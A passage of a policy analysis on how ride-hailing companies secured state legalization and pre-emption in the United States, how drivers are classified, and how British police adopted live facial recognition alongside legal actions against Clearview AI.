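In *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, Culpepper and Thelen (2019) offer a broader theory of why politicians hesitate to act against such companies. They argue that very large companies that control how many consumers get goods, services and information have "platform power". Policymakers defer to these companies because consumers rely on them and may resist rules that threaten the service. In an interview with Good Authority, *Uber wants to limit its drivers' rights in California*, Thelen said that this power goes well beyond what companies gain from lobbying and campaign contributions.

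New York in 2015 fits the theory well, and so does the link between user campaigns and legalization. The link between user campaigns and stricter rules fits less easily. Wanting Uber to exist gave riders no reason to want underinsured cars or drivers with unchecked records. Their support seems to have protected the company from closure more than from regulation. Uber got better terms for operating legally through lobbyists, whose influence the theory plays down, than through user campaigns.

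Other research also suggests that platform power has limits. Valdez (2022), in *The politics of Uber*, compared New York, Madrid and Berlin and found that platforms often adapt to existing rules while continuing to challenge them, which she calls "contentious compliance". Thelen's earlier *Regulating Uber* (2018) describes responses ranging from a warm welcome to outright bans. The conflicts in the United States, Germany and Sweden were over different issues, which drew in different groups. If consumer loyalty alone determined the outcomes, they should have varied less.

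### Where user support fails

A company with few users cannot get many people to write to lawmakers on its behalf. Tesla wanted to sell its electric cars directly to buyers, which many states prohibited to protect car dealers. Its cheapest car cost about $70,000 until shortly before Barry and Pollman wrote in 2016, so few voters owned one or sympathized with those who did. Tesla relied more on lobbyists, spending over half a million dollars a year on them in Texas. It won in several states, but some of the victories were limited in scope. New Jersey's law, for example, allowed it four dealerships and in effect applied to no other carmaker.

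A large user base does not help a company much if each user gains little. In November 2015, New York's attorney general declared that the fantasy sports companies DraftKings and FanDuel were breaking the law. DraftKings replied that it had over half a million customers in the state. Barry and Pollman doubted that this argument would work, because many casual players might not care and a small group of experts won most of the prize money. This was a prediction, since both companies were still operating when Barry and Pollman wrote.

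Some platforms also lose contact with their users. A customer who finds a hairdresser through an app can book the next haircut by phone, and the app's owner then loses both the fee and a way to ask the customer for political help. This was less of a risk for Uber because passengers usually want whichever driver is nearest.

User support protects a company least when its harms have visible victims, particularly victims who are not customers. An additional Uber car adds to the delay for people stuck in traffic, whether or not they use the app. Barry and Pollman make a related point about pollution that flows downstream to other cities: local support for a business is poor evidence of its merits when outsiders bear the harm.

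Opinion turned against Uber in New York. According to Marxist Sociology's *We Break It, You Buy It* (2022), an account hostile to Uber, taxi and Uber drivers found they could no longer make a living, and nine drivers died by suicide. The city's taxi workers' alliance publicized the drivers' stories. Environmentalists joined it when they learned how much Uber had added to traffic, and some customers left the company after it appeared to undercut a taxi strike at the city's airports in support of immigrants. Seidl (2022), in *The politics of platform capitalism*, also studied New York and concluded that the success of regulation depends on how broad a coalition its supporters can build.

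Uber still had its riders, app and contact lists when the council voted for the cap in 2018. But drivers' financial hardship, which Uber's 2015 advertisements had cited as a reason to oppose a cap, had become an argument for one.

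## How lawmakers legalized ride-hailing

Riders' loyalty kept ride-hailing companies open in many American cities, but it did not make their service legal. As long as a taxi or limousine law covered their drivers, a new mayor could start enforcing it at any time. Between 2013 and 2018, the companies got lasting permission to operate in nearly every state.

### From tolerance to a new legal category

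Legalization usually followed a period in which officials knew about the service and did not stop it. Tolerance could vary within one state. In 2014, ride-hailing appeared to violate Michigan law. Ann Arbor had tried to keep the companies out, while Lansing had been more welcoming, according to *Ride-sharing companies may get a lift from state lawmakers* (Carmody, 2014). State legislators were already working on a bill to legalize the companies.

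Atlanta never reached a decision on ride-hailing. *Uber Politics* (Rosebrook, 2019), a political science dissertation on how states and cities responded to ride-hailing companies, describes a city committee that was reviewing outdated taxi rules when Uber arrived in mid-2012. The committee was stuck, so a downtown business district hired a consultant to help it. Uber had been operating for at least six months when the recommendations reached the mayor, but ride-hailing was not part of the discussion. When Georgia passed a state law in 2015, the city still had not adopted new rules for taxis or ride-hailing. The city's inaction hardly amounted to de facto legitimation, as was also the case in California before 2013.

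In 2013, California's utilities commission ended the uncertainty by creating a new legal category, the transportation network company. This was the first state-level ruling to legalize ride-hailing statewide, according to *Transportation Network Companies* (Goodin and Moran, 2017), testimony to a Texas Senate committee. The commission acted under its existing powers, without needing a new statute. Other states typically define these companies by their use of a digital platform, rides arranged in advance and drivers' personal vehicles.

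Lawmakers can admit ride-hailing companies under a separate category without repealing the taxi rules, so taxi owners can keep part of their old market. Goodin and Moran compared 35 ride-hailing laws and agreements in force in May 2016, and 23 barred ride-hailing drivers from picking up people who hail a car on the street. However, the category does not fit well with the reasoning behind it. California's commission had told Uber that ordering a car by app did not change the service, but then defined the new companies partly by their use of an app.

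### Forty-nine states in about four years

Colorado passed the first state statute in 2014. Its governor, John Hickenlooper, a Democrat and former entrepreneur, supported the bill, although the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a Republican-affiliated group that writes model bills for state legislators, had helped draft it. Other states followed quickly.

| Date | States with a ride-hailing law |
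|---|---|
| 2014 | Colorado passes the first statute |
| May 2016 | 33 and the District of Columbia |
| March 1, 2017 | 43 and the District of Columbia |
| June 2017 | 48 and the District of Columbia |
| End of 2018 | 49, all except Oregon |

The June 2017 count comes from the Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *Transportation Network Company (TNC) Legislation*. The two counts before it come from Goodin and Moran, and the last count comes from Rosebrook. Six of the 43 states in the March 2017 count, including Texas, had regulated only insurance.

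Some bills failed at first. According to Xconomy's *Battle to Regulate Uber, Lyft Moves From City Halls to State Capitols* (2015), bills stalled or died that year in Texas, Florida, New Mexico and Mississippi, in some cases because legislators wanted more insurance than the companies would accept.

Deerfield and Elert (2022), in *Entrepreneurship and Regulatory Voids*, measured how long states took to legalize ride-hailing after its local, often illegal launch. They found that states with greater regulatory freedom legalized it faster. A plausible reason is that lightly regulated states have fewer protected businesses to defend the old rules. California, which is not known for light regulation, was an exception. It was the first state to legalize ride-hailing, about a year after Lyft and Sidecar launched, while Georgia took about three years from Uber's arrival in Atlanta.

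Rosebrook's statistical models of state adoption between 2009 and 2018 did not find strong evidence that state politics or institutions explained adoption. The two studies used different measures, so they could both be right. States also varied little, because over half had passed nearly identical laws within 18 months of the first. Rosebrook attributes the speed to an alliance of interest groups and to model bills, which a legislature can adopt without working out its own rules.

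In New York State outside New York City, the companies waited for a statute before launching. *Ridesharing Start Date Moved Up*, a state senator's press release (Bishop, 2017), announced that they could begin on June 29, 2017. Legislators had moved the date up by ten days so that the service would be running for the Fourth of July. Evidently, lawmakers could legalize ride-hailing in an area before companies launched there. But by 2017 these legislators had watched the service operate for years in New York City and most other states, so this case doesn't show that they would have acted if every company had waited.

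### What the laws required

Insurance was the most urgent problem. A driver's personal policy often contains a "livery exclusion", which lets the insurer refuse a claim if the car was carrying passengers for money. The companies insured rides but relied mainly on drivers' own policies while drivers waited for a request, so a pedestrian hit during that time might have found that nobody would pay.

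In 2015 Uber, Lyft and many insurers agreed on a model bill that divides a driver's work into three periods. While the driver is logged in and waiting, the policy must cover at least $50,000 per injured person, $100,000 for all injuries in an accident and $25,000 for property damage. From the time the driver accepts a ride until the passenger gets out, the minimum is $1 million. Many states passed similar laws. Arizona required only $250,000 while a passenger was in the car, which Xconomy noted was less than the companies already provided.

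Goodin and Moran counted how many of the 35 laws and agreements they reviewed addressed each of 31 policies. Nevada addressed 24 of the policies, the most of any state, and Washington State addressed only three, all on insurance.

| Policy | Laws or agreements that addressed it, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Insurance | 35 |
| Background checks on drivers | 30 |
| Disclosure of fares to passengers | 27 |
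| A company permit | 24 |
| A vehicle inspection or similar check | 23 |
| Keeping driver and trip records | 22 |
| Letting passengers request a wheelchair-accessible ride | 18 |
| Drivers' employment status | 8 |
| Additional reporting of data | 5 |
| Limits on drivers' hours | 4 |
| Limits on surge pricing in an emergency | 3 |

Policies protecting passengers and crash victims were common, but none of the 31 policies capped the number of cars or set minimum pay for drivers. This matches a pattern that Kang, in *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024), takes from earlier research: Uber accepted some safety and consumer rules but successfully resisted controls on prices and market entry.

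Permit fees varied widely. Montana charged $500 a year and refunded $300 if no public hearing was needed, while Colorado charged every company $111,250. Georgia based its fee on fleet size, from $1,500 for up to five vehicles to $300,000 for more than a thousand. A flat fee like Colorado's is trivial for Uber but could keep a local startup with twenty drivers from operating.

### How states overruled cities

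Many of these statutes also pre-empted local authority, meaning that they barred cities from making their own rules. California's 2013 decision had already taken away San Francisco's power to regulate Uber, as Mobility Lab points out, and Colorado's 2014 statute barred any future city or county rules. By May 2016, 21 of Goodin and Moran's 35 laws and agreements pre-empted local authority. Racabi, a labor law scholar at Cornell, later counted 42 states that did so.

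Most pre-emption clauses do not override airport rules or local traffic and parking rules, and a few exempt large cities such as New York. In a few states, a city may ban ride-hailing but may not regulate it in any other way, so a mayor who wants only to require fingerprint checks must either go without them or ban the service. In Illinois, by contrast, cities may regulate ride-hailing more strictly than the state does, but not more leniently.

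The companies argued for uniform rules. In 2017, Uber urged Alabama legislators to pass a statewide law in *Why Alabama Lawmakers Shouldn’t Adjourn Without One Set of Ridesharing Rules*, citing 42 states that had already done so. The argument has practical merit, because a ride can cross several suburbs and a driver can't reasonably hold a different permit for each. But a state could solve that problem with uniform insurance and licensing rules and still let cities manage their own traffic.

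In 2015 the city council of Austin, Texas, required fingerprint checks for ride-hailing drivers, vehicle identification and safety checks, and reports from the companies. It also banned pickups in certain areas. Uber and Lyft funded a ballot initiative to weaken the rules and ran television advertisements with the message "Don't take Uber away." Uber also added a horse-drawn carriage option to its app to mock what it called 19th-century regulations. Voters rejected the initiative in May 2016 by 56% to 44%, and both companies left the city.

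Austin had accepted ride-hailing, but on conditions that its two largest providers would not meet. Kang reports that surveys found most residents had little trouble without them. Three-quarters of residents commuted by car, few relied on ride-hailing, and smaller companies that accepted the fingerprint rule filled the gap.

A year later, in May 2017, the Texas legislature passed House Bill 100, a statewide law that nullified all local ride-hailing rules. Twenty Texas cities had adopted such rules between 2014 and 2016. The companies had lost a public vote in Austin, but they got the rules they preferred from the legislature, which answers to voters across Texas.

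In Philadelphia, a local agency relented even faster. The city's parking authority, which also regulates taxis, had run stings to catch Uber and Lyft drivers. It gave the companies temporary permission to operate around the Democratic National Convention of July 2016, partly because of the event and a shortage of public transit. Taxi drivers challenged the permission in court and won an injunction, which an appeals court overturned two years later. The injunction had little effect because the state legislature had used the budget to allow ride-hailing in Philadelphia from July 13 to September 30. A permanent statewide law followed in November with bipartisan support.

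Rosebrook tried to determine whether such cases are typical, using data on every state and local ride-hailing rule through 2018. In a conference paper, *Who Governs What?* (2019), she reported that states pre-empted cities and adopted rules the companies favored when the companies lobbied them, particularly in the year after a city had restricted the service. States did not respond to the arrival of ride-hailing itself or copy popular local policies, she reported. The companies seem to have turned to state governments after losing in cities.

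Her dissertation from the same year is more cautious. It stresses what she calls functional fit, the tendency of an issue to go to the level of government that already handles similar ones. American states regulate insurance, so once legislators saw ride-hailing as an insurance problem, a state law seemed natural. Cities regulate land use, and only 22 states had passed laws on short-term rentals by 2018, mostly leaving cities in charge. Airbnb, like Uber, was a rich company with many users, which makes the comparison useful. But Uber had sought state laws from the beginning, while Airbnb became politically active later and fought fewer public battles in state legislatures. The difference may therefore be due as much to what the companies asked for as to how states and cities usually divide their work.

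### Whether drivers are employees

The first laws mostly left open whether drivers are employees, who are entitled to protections such as a minimum wage, or independent contractors, who generally are not. Only eight of the 35 laws and agreements in May 2016 mentioned the question. Racabi later counted 32 state laws that did, most of which supported the companies' position that drivers are contractors.

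States kept ride-hailing drivers from being classified as employees in several ways. Utah's statute declares that drivers are independent contractors. More commonly, state laws presume that drivers are contractors if the company meets four or five conditions. Courts consider control when they decide who is an employee, and North Dakota's law provides that a company does not control its drivers unless a written contract provides for it. In 2017 and 2018, seven states also passed broader laws that exempted workers on other platforms from state employment rules. Racabi concluded that companies that had once asked for forgiveness instead of permission had now written their interests into state law.

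In 2019, California passed Assembly Bill 5, which treats workers as employees unless the company can show otherwise. Uber, Lyft and several delivery companies responded with Proposition 22, a ballot measure that classified app-based drivers as independent contractors with some guaranteed pay and benefits. Voters approved it in November 2020. Its opponents argued in court that only the legislature could decide who receives workers' compensation, but the California Supreme Court upheld the measure in July 2024.

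In 2025, the California legislature passed Assembly Bill 1340, which lets ride-hailing drivers unionize and bargain collectively while remaining contractors. Proposition 22 had not given them those rights. The law took effect in 2026. Massachusetts set minimum earnings for drivers through a legal settlement, and New York City uses a formula to set minimum pay per trip.

The law in most American states, including West Virginia, presumes that ride-hailing drivers are contractors. The European Union adopted the opposite presumption in its Platform Work Directive of 2024, which treats people who work through an app as employees if the platform controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise.

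About 43 million people in the European Union work through platforms, and the European Commission estimates that companies wrongly classify one in five of them as self-employed. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), which argues for stronger protection, explains that the EU's platform work directive also regulates management by algorithm. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems evaluate them and consult workers' representatives before changing those systems. Only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker.

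Only four member states put the directive into national law by the deadline of December 2, 2026 (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*). They were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers an employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

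On the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for delaying a directive on whistleblowers. Regulators and courts have acted without waiting for the new laws. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

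Where ride-hailing was already legal, the directive reopens the terms on which it was accepted, but not its right to operate. How much changes will depend on how national laws define control and who checks for it. Stawiska reported that unions feared some governments would use the new legislation to weaken their existing labor laws.

### Whether the result was better law

The old taxi rules were hard to defend. Cities began limiting the number of cabs in the 1930s, when there were too many, and many still did so decades later. In New York, a medallion, the permit to operate one cab, sold for more than $1 million in 2013. Buyers were paying largely for protection from competition, and passengers faced higher fares and longer waits as a result. By 2016 the price had dropped below $200,000, and medallion owners bore the loss, including people who had bought near the peak.

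Riders gained a great deal. Technical.ly cites an economic study that used Uber's surge prices, which rise when demand is high, to estimate how much more riders would have been willing to pay than they did. This "consumer surplus" was about $1.60 for each dollar spent on UberX, so a rider who paid $10 would on average have been willing to pay $26. The surplus across the United States was about $6.8 billion in 2015. In a test of 1,680 trips in Los Angeles, ride-hailing cost about 40% less than taxis on the same routes, and the wait was about a quarter as long. About one in five people who ordered a taxi were never picked up.

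The $6.8 billion includes only benefits to riders. City surveys suggest that about 60% of rides added a car trip, because the riders would otherwise have taken public transit, walked, cycled or not travelled. Only about 20% replaced a taxi. In San Francisco, drivers cover about 20% of ride-hailing mileage without a passenger, and in New York up to 50%. A study of American metropolitan areas linked the arrival of ride-hailing to congestion that lasted 4.5% longer and to an 8.9% fall in transit ridership.

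Drivers' pay is harder to assess. Uber advertised gross earnings of $18 to $24 an hour in major markets in 2015. A study in the Denver region found an average of $15.57 before expenses and $5.72 to $10.46 after them, depending on how the researchers counted the cost of the car. But drivers also value choosing their own hours. By one estimate, they would work less than a third as much if they had to accept fixed shifts.

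The gains to riders are a strong argument for letting ride-hailing operate, and the taxi industry's record strengthens it. They are a much weaker argument for a law with no congestion charge or minimum pay for drivers, because a state could have added both and kept most of the benefit to riders. Pre-emption made the omission worse by preventing local governments from adding these rules themselves. New York State exempted New York City from pre-emption, so the city was able to cap the number of cars in 2018 and set drivers' pay.

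The companies' influence over the drafting may also have made it harder for other businesses to compete. *Paving the way for continued innovation in ridesharing*, a study by the free-market think tank R Street, argues that the new laws "calcified the business model" of the existing companies. For example, 16 of the 35 laws and agreements prohibited cash payments, which suits companies that charge a stored credit card but shuts out any that might serve people without one. Most of the regional rivals of 2013 have disappeared, though probably more because of Uber's and Lyft's size and funding than because of the statutes.

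Kang offers the fullest defense of how the law changed. He argues that if Uber had asked permission first, regulators would probably have refused, and the public would never have learned what it was missing. By launching, the company let people try the service, forced officials to reconsider rules that few voters had noticed, and made public opinion matter in a dispute that lobbyists would otherwise have settled in private.

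Miami-Dade County required passengers to book any hired car other than a taxi at least an hour ahead and to pay more than three times the taxi rate. Uber put more than 10,000 drivers on the road anyway and paid their fines. When the chair of the county commission, a former taxi driver, proposed a restrictive bill in January 2016, Uber asked its customers to object. The chair withdrew the bill within days, and the county later removed many of its rules for both taxis and ride-hailing.

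Kang does not claim that companies always win this way, or that they should. Electric scooter companies copied Uber's methods, but people disliked having scooters scattered across the sidewalks, and cities restricted and impounded them. Airbnb lost support in New York as residents came to blame it for higher rents. Kang sees these defeats as evidence that the process works, because the public could still reject the services after trying them.

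Kang's argument is weaker for harms that users do not notice. A rider can judge the fare and the wait after one trip, but cannot see how much that trip slowed a bus or what the driver earned after paying for the car. Congestion from ride-hailing harms many people a little each, and Kang criticizes the old taxi rules for the same thing.

Austin is the larger difficulty for the claim that public support decides the outcome. Kang calls the public's response to these companies a "quasi-referendum", and Austin held an actual referendum. Its residents, who had used the service and heard an expensive campaign from both companies, voted to keep the fingerprint rule, but the state later overrode them. Kang treats the vote as evidence for the claim and mentions the override only in a footnote.

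## Facial recognition when the state is the customer

British police forces have used live facial recognition for about ten years without a statute written for it, and the government now plans to pass one. The technology has no paying users, and most of the people police scan in the street never agreed to take part. Uber needed riders before it could put pressure on a mayor, but the police don't need public supporters because they belong to the state and advise the ministers who propose laws on policing.

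Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist in real time. Software turns each face into a set of numbers and scores its similarity to the faces on the watchlist. If a score exceeds a chosen threshold, the system alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more of the people the police are looking for. In retrospective facial recognition, officers run a similar search later, usually comparing a security camera image with an archive of custody photographs.

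### British trials without a statute

London's Metropolitan Police first tried live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2016. South Wales Police used it in June 2017 at the Champions League soccer final in Cardiff, where 2,297 of 2,470 alerts were wrong. By the spring of 2019, South Wales Police had used it about 50 times and may have scanned half a million faces.

Neither force had asked Parliament for permission. They relied on their general power to prevent and detect crime, along with data protection law and a national code on surveillance cameras. None of those rules covered scanning a crowd against a watchlist in any detail, so the legal position was unclear.

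The Metropolitan Police called its early deployments trials and let two academics from the University of Essex, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, evaluate six of them. The academics could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct, and in 2019 they warned that a court might well find the trials unlawful. In January 2020 the force announced that it would start using the technology operationally.

The campaign group StopWatch argues that police have repeatedly introduced biometric surveillance first and looked for a legal justification later. This description fits the two forces' early use, although they believed they already had the power they needed, and a court largely agreed that they did.

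### What the Bridges appeal decided

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, was near the facial recognition cameras while shopping in December 2017 and again at a protest outside an arms fair in March 2018. He sued South Wales Police with the support of Liberty, a human rights organization. He lost in the High Court in 2019 and won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020.

Even after his victory, police did not need a new act of Parliament to use facial recognition. The High Court had held that officers' common-law powers, which come from judges' decisions rather than statute, allowed them to film and compare faces, and the appeal left that finding in place. The Court of Appeal also accepted that data protection law, the camera code and a force's own published policies could together regulate the technology, if the policies were precise enough.

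Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and a state may interfere with it only "in accordance with the law". To meet this test, the state needs both a power to act and rules that limit how officers use that power, so that people are protected from arbitrary decisions. South Wales Police's policies failed this test because they left too much to individual officers in deciding whom to put on a watchlist and where to put the cameras. A watchlist could include anyone about whom the force wanted intelligence.

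The court also found the force's data protection assessment deficient because it wrongly assumed that the deployment complied with Article 8. It further found that the force had never checked whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities, although equality law required it to consider possible discrimination. The manufacturer would not disclose its training data, but the court did not accept commercial secrecy as an excuse.

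The court rejected Bridges's argument that the scans were disproportionate. The judges thought the effect on him was negligible and refused to multiply it by the number of other people scanned. This reasoning favors any practice that affects many people slightly, as ride-hailing did by adding to congestion.

The remedy was a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully. The expected penalty, F in the earlier formula for launching or asking, was close to zero, and the force could resume deployments once it had rewritten its policies. Its chief constable said the force could work with the ruling. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards, published national guidance on watchlists and locations in March 2022, and South Wales Police resumed deployments that year. The ruling therefore led to acceptance under conditions written mostly by the police.

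### Expansion before the consultation

In August 2025 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, announced ten new vans with facial recognition cameras for seven forces outside London. The Metropolitan Police mounted fixed cameras on street furniture in Croydon, south London, that October. Ministers opened a public consultation on December 4, about nine years after the first trial. In a statement published by Parliament, the government acknowledged that it had to address questions "about the state’s powers to process its citizens’ biometric data".

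In its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), the Home Office reported 962 arrests in London following live facial recognition deployments between September 2024 and September 2025. The Metropolitan Police scanned about 3.1 million faces in that period, according to its annual report, or roughly 3,300 for each arrest. There were ten false alerts, so the technology had improved greatly since Cardiff in 2017. Eight of the ten concerned Black people, though ten cases are too few to measure bias reliably.

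The 962 arrests are evidence that the technology is useful, but they don't show how many of those people the police would have caught anyway, or how many a court later convicted. They also show an advantage of deploying first. A force that had waited for a statute would have had no such arrests to report, and its critics could only have described possible harms.

The retrospective system performed worse in tests. The National Physical Laboratory, a government research institute, examined the software police used to search their national database, and the Home Office published the results in December 2025. At one setting, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. More than five years earlier, the Court of Appeal had told South Wales Police to check its live system for this kind of difference.

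The Guardian reported that month that police chiefs had raised the threshold to reduce the bias, but reversed the decision after forces complained of losing leads. At the higher threshold, the share of searches producing a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The forces were the users and could complain directly to the officials who had chosen the setting, so no company had to organize a petition.

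The consultation was still open in January 2026 when the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, announced a nationwide rollout of live facial recognition. The rollout was part of police reforms that included more than £140 million for new technology, according to Central FM's *Facial recognition technology to be rolled out nationally*. Respondents could still influence the rules, but ministers had already decided to go ahead with the rollout.

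Some legislators wanted rules in place before live facial recognition was used, at least at protests. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records a House of Lords amendment that would have required a senior officer to confirm, before imposing conditions on a march or assembly, that the technology would not be in use. The restriction would have lasted until both houses approved a statutory code of practice. Ministers were still promising such a code in November.

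### The law the government has promised

The government published its response on November 4, 2026. The government intends to give police and other public bodies specific powers to use facial recognition and similar technologies, and to attach obligations to those powers. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) presents this partly as a way for police to innovate consistently and adopt new surveillance technologies, with safeguards. A new independent body would take over and extend the work of the existing overseers.

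The accompanying announcement, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), gives more detail:

- Police could use facial recognition only when it was proportionate and based on intelligence that wanted people might be in the area.
- Independent testers would have to check the technology for bias by age, gender and race.
- The new body could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using it in extreme cases.
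- A statutory code would set rules for police, and a separate code would cover shops and other businesses.

The first condition addresses where police can use facial recognition, an issue on which South Wales Police lost in court in 2020. How much it restricts them will depend on the drafting, because on almost any day police could reasonably believe that someone they are looking for might pass through a busy London station.

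The same announcement included an £11 million investment to triple the number of vans. It credited the Croydon cameras with 173 arrests in six months and said crime in the area had fallen by 10.5% from the previous year. Without a comparison to a similar area that had no cameras, that figure cannot show how much of the fall the cameras caused. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their legal restrictions. The other 79 stops led to no such arrest. Supporters might consider those stops useful supervision, while critics might object that police were stopping people who were obeying the law.

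*UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (Ward, 2026) reports that the consultation received 1,261 online submissions and 588 emails, which the Home Office did not treat as representative of public opinion. The consultation also used a representative survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales. The government concluded that the public supported a specific law but disagreed about what it should contain.

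The main critics had been asking for a law for years. Liberty (2026) welcomed the government's commitment in May but argued that safeguards "should have been in place" before the cameras reached town centers. Big Brother Watch, a privacy campaign group, had complained in its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) that the technology had spread through police forces and businesses without specific legislation. In *Civil Liberties Risks to Watch For in the King’s Speech* (2026), it called for a law limiting police use to the most serious cases and protecting the public from constant scanning.

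Regulators were more supportive. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, backed responsible police use in *Information Commissioner’s response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), if it was lawful, proportionate and transparent. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, an independent official who oversees police use of biometrics, welcomed the November proposals. But in the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, who would decide whether each technology was acceptable, and whether the new body would have enough money. He had also seen forces use live facial recognition in different ways.

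Critics who want a new law may find it harder to challenge the police once they get one. Bridges won because the existing rules left officers too much discretion. If Parliament passes clear but permissive rules, a future claimant will no longer have that argument and will have to show that the scanning is disproportionate, which Bridges failed to do.

The law does not exist yet, though a minister confirmed in May that the Police Reform Bill would contain the framework (Parallel Parliament, *Police*, 2026). Mahmood told members of Parliament in September that drafting was well under way (Home Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). On November 17, Webster was still waiting for the government to put the bill before Parliament. The committee opened an inquiry into police technology on November 25, with evidence due by February 3 (*New inquiry*, 2026). Meanwhile, the Home Office was considering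 live facial recognition at transport hubs and public events for immigration enforcement, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026).

Parliament would probably have legislated eventually even if police had waited, because it had already passed laws on fingerprints and DNA. The decade of use more likely affected which question ministers considered. By 2025 they were asking how police should use live facial recognition rather than whether they should, and a ban would have meant taking away equipment that forces already owned and credited with hundreds of arrests.

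### Clearview AI and fines it has not paid

Clearview AI, an American company, also sold its software to the police. It copied photographs of people from websites and social media without asking them and built a searchable database. An officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, and the software returns similar faces with links to the pages where they appeared. When The New York Times revealed the company's work in January 2020, Clearview had more than three billion images and said over 600 law enforcement agencies had used its product in the previous year.

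Clearview had offered officers free trials, sometimes without their superiors' knowledge. BuzzFeed News later counted 1,803 public agencies whose employees had used or tested the software by February 2020. Clearview's growth resembles Uber's more than the British trials do, because the company quickly won over individual users who then had a reason to want to keep the software. But those users were police officers, and the people in the photographs were not customers.

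The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, requires a company to have a legal ground for processing personal data, and European regulators found that Clearview had none. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not complied, and the Netherlands imposed €30.5 million in 2024. The fines total €95.7 million.

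The fines are hard to collect because Clearview has no office in the European Union, so regulators have no obvious assets to seize there, and American courts traditionally don't enforce other countries' fines. The company called the Dutch decision unlawful and unenforceable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, hoping that the threat of prosecution would work where fines had not.

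Regulators could reach Clearview's customers more easily than the company itself. Sweden's privacy authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 for using Clearview unlawfully. A police force cannot leave the regulator's jurisdiction to avoid a fine, and it has a strong interest in being seen to obey the law.

Britain's Information Commissioner fined Clearview more than £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. A tribunal held in 2023 that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction because Clearview was serving foreign police. A higher tribunal largely restored the Commissioner's case in October 2025, and Clearview appealed.

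The Court of Appeal heard the case from October 19 to 21, 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, explained the three issues using a summary by Privacy International, a charity that supports the regulator. British data protection law applies to a foreign company that monitors the behavior of people in the United Kingdom or whose data processing relates to such monitoring. The court must decide whether Clearview does the monitoring itself, whether its processing relates to monitoring by its customers, and whether it is exempt from the law because those customers are foreign states. Privacy International argues that if Clearview itself does the monitoring, the appeal fails and the court need not settle the last question.

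Clearview denies monitoring anyone's behavior and argues that a deletion order could end its business, according to Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. Such orders worry a company like Clearview more than fines do because it can leave a foreign fine unpaid, while a deletion order targets the database, which is its product. No judgment had appeared by early December 2026.

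Clearview has kept its most important customer, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), throughout. ICE signed a $3.75 million contract with the company in September 2025. *Clearview stories* (Cushing and Masnick, July 2026) described ICE's spending on Clearview and a leaked document, obtained by 404 Media, that listed facial recognition apps among the surveillance tools available across the agency.

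### Illinois lets people sue

U.S. residents who object to Clearview have had the most success under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. The law requires a private company to tell people in writing that it is collecting their fingerprints, face geometry or similar data, and to get their written consent. It also bars the company from selling the data.

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act gets its force from a private right of action, which lets people sue without waiting for a regulator. A successful claimant can collect $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual damages if they are higher, plus legal fees. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held that people can sue without proving any injury beyond the violation itself.

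A company that negligently collected face scans from one million people in Illinois could owe $1 billion. In 2023 the state supreme court held that each scan counted as a separate violation, and the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that its employees' fingerprint scans could cost it more than $17 billion. Legislators amended the law in 2024 so that a person can recover only once for repeated collection by the same company using the same method.

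The statute does not apply to state and local government agencies, or to their contractors while they are working for them. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case over photo tagging under the law, but Illinois police are free under it to run their own facial recognition. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) could use the law against Clearview because Clearview was a private company that had scraped faces and also offered its product to businesses.

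The ACLU sued Clearview in 2020 and settled in May 2022. Clearview agreed never to sell access to its database to most private businesses and individuals nationwide. It also agreed not to provide access to state and local agencies in Illinois, including police, for five years, until 2027, and to stop giving officers free trials without their employers' approval. It could still sell to federal agencies and to police in other states, so the settlement took away the customers it could most easily lose and left it with the government.

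Plaintiffs in a separate class action sought money on behalf of people across the country. Clearview could not afford anything close to the statutory damages, so the lawyers negotiated a settlement in company equity. If the company went public or was sold, class members would share the value of a 23% stake, worth about $51.75 million at a $225 million valuation. A court-appointed representative could instead demand 17% of Clearview's revenue for a period. A federal judge approved the deal in March 2025, over the objections of more than twenty state attorneys general.

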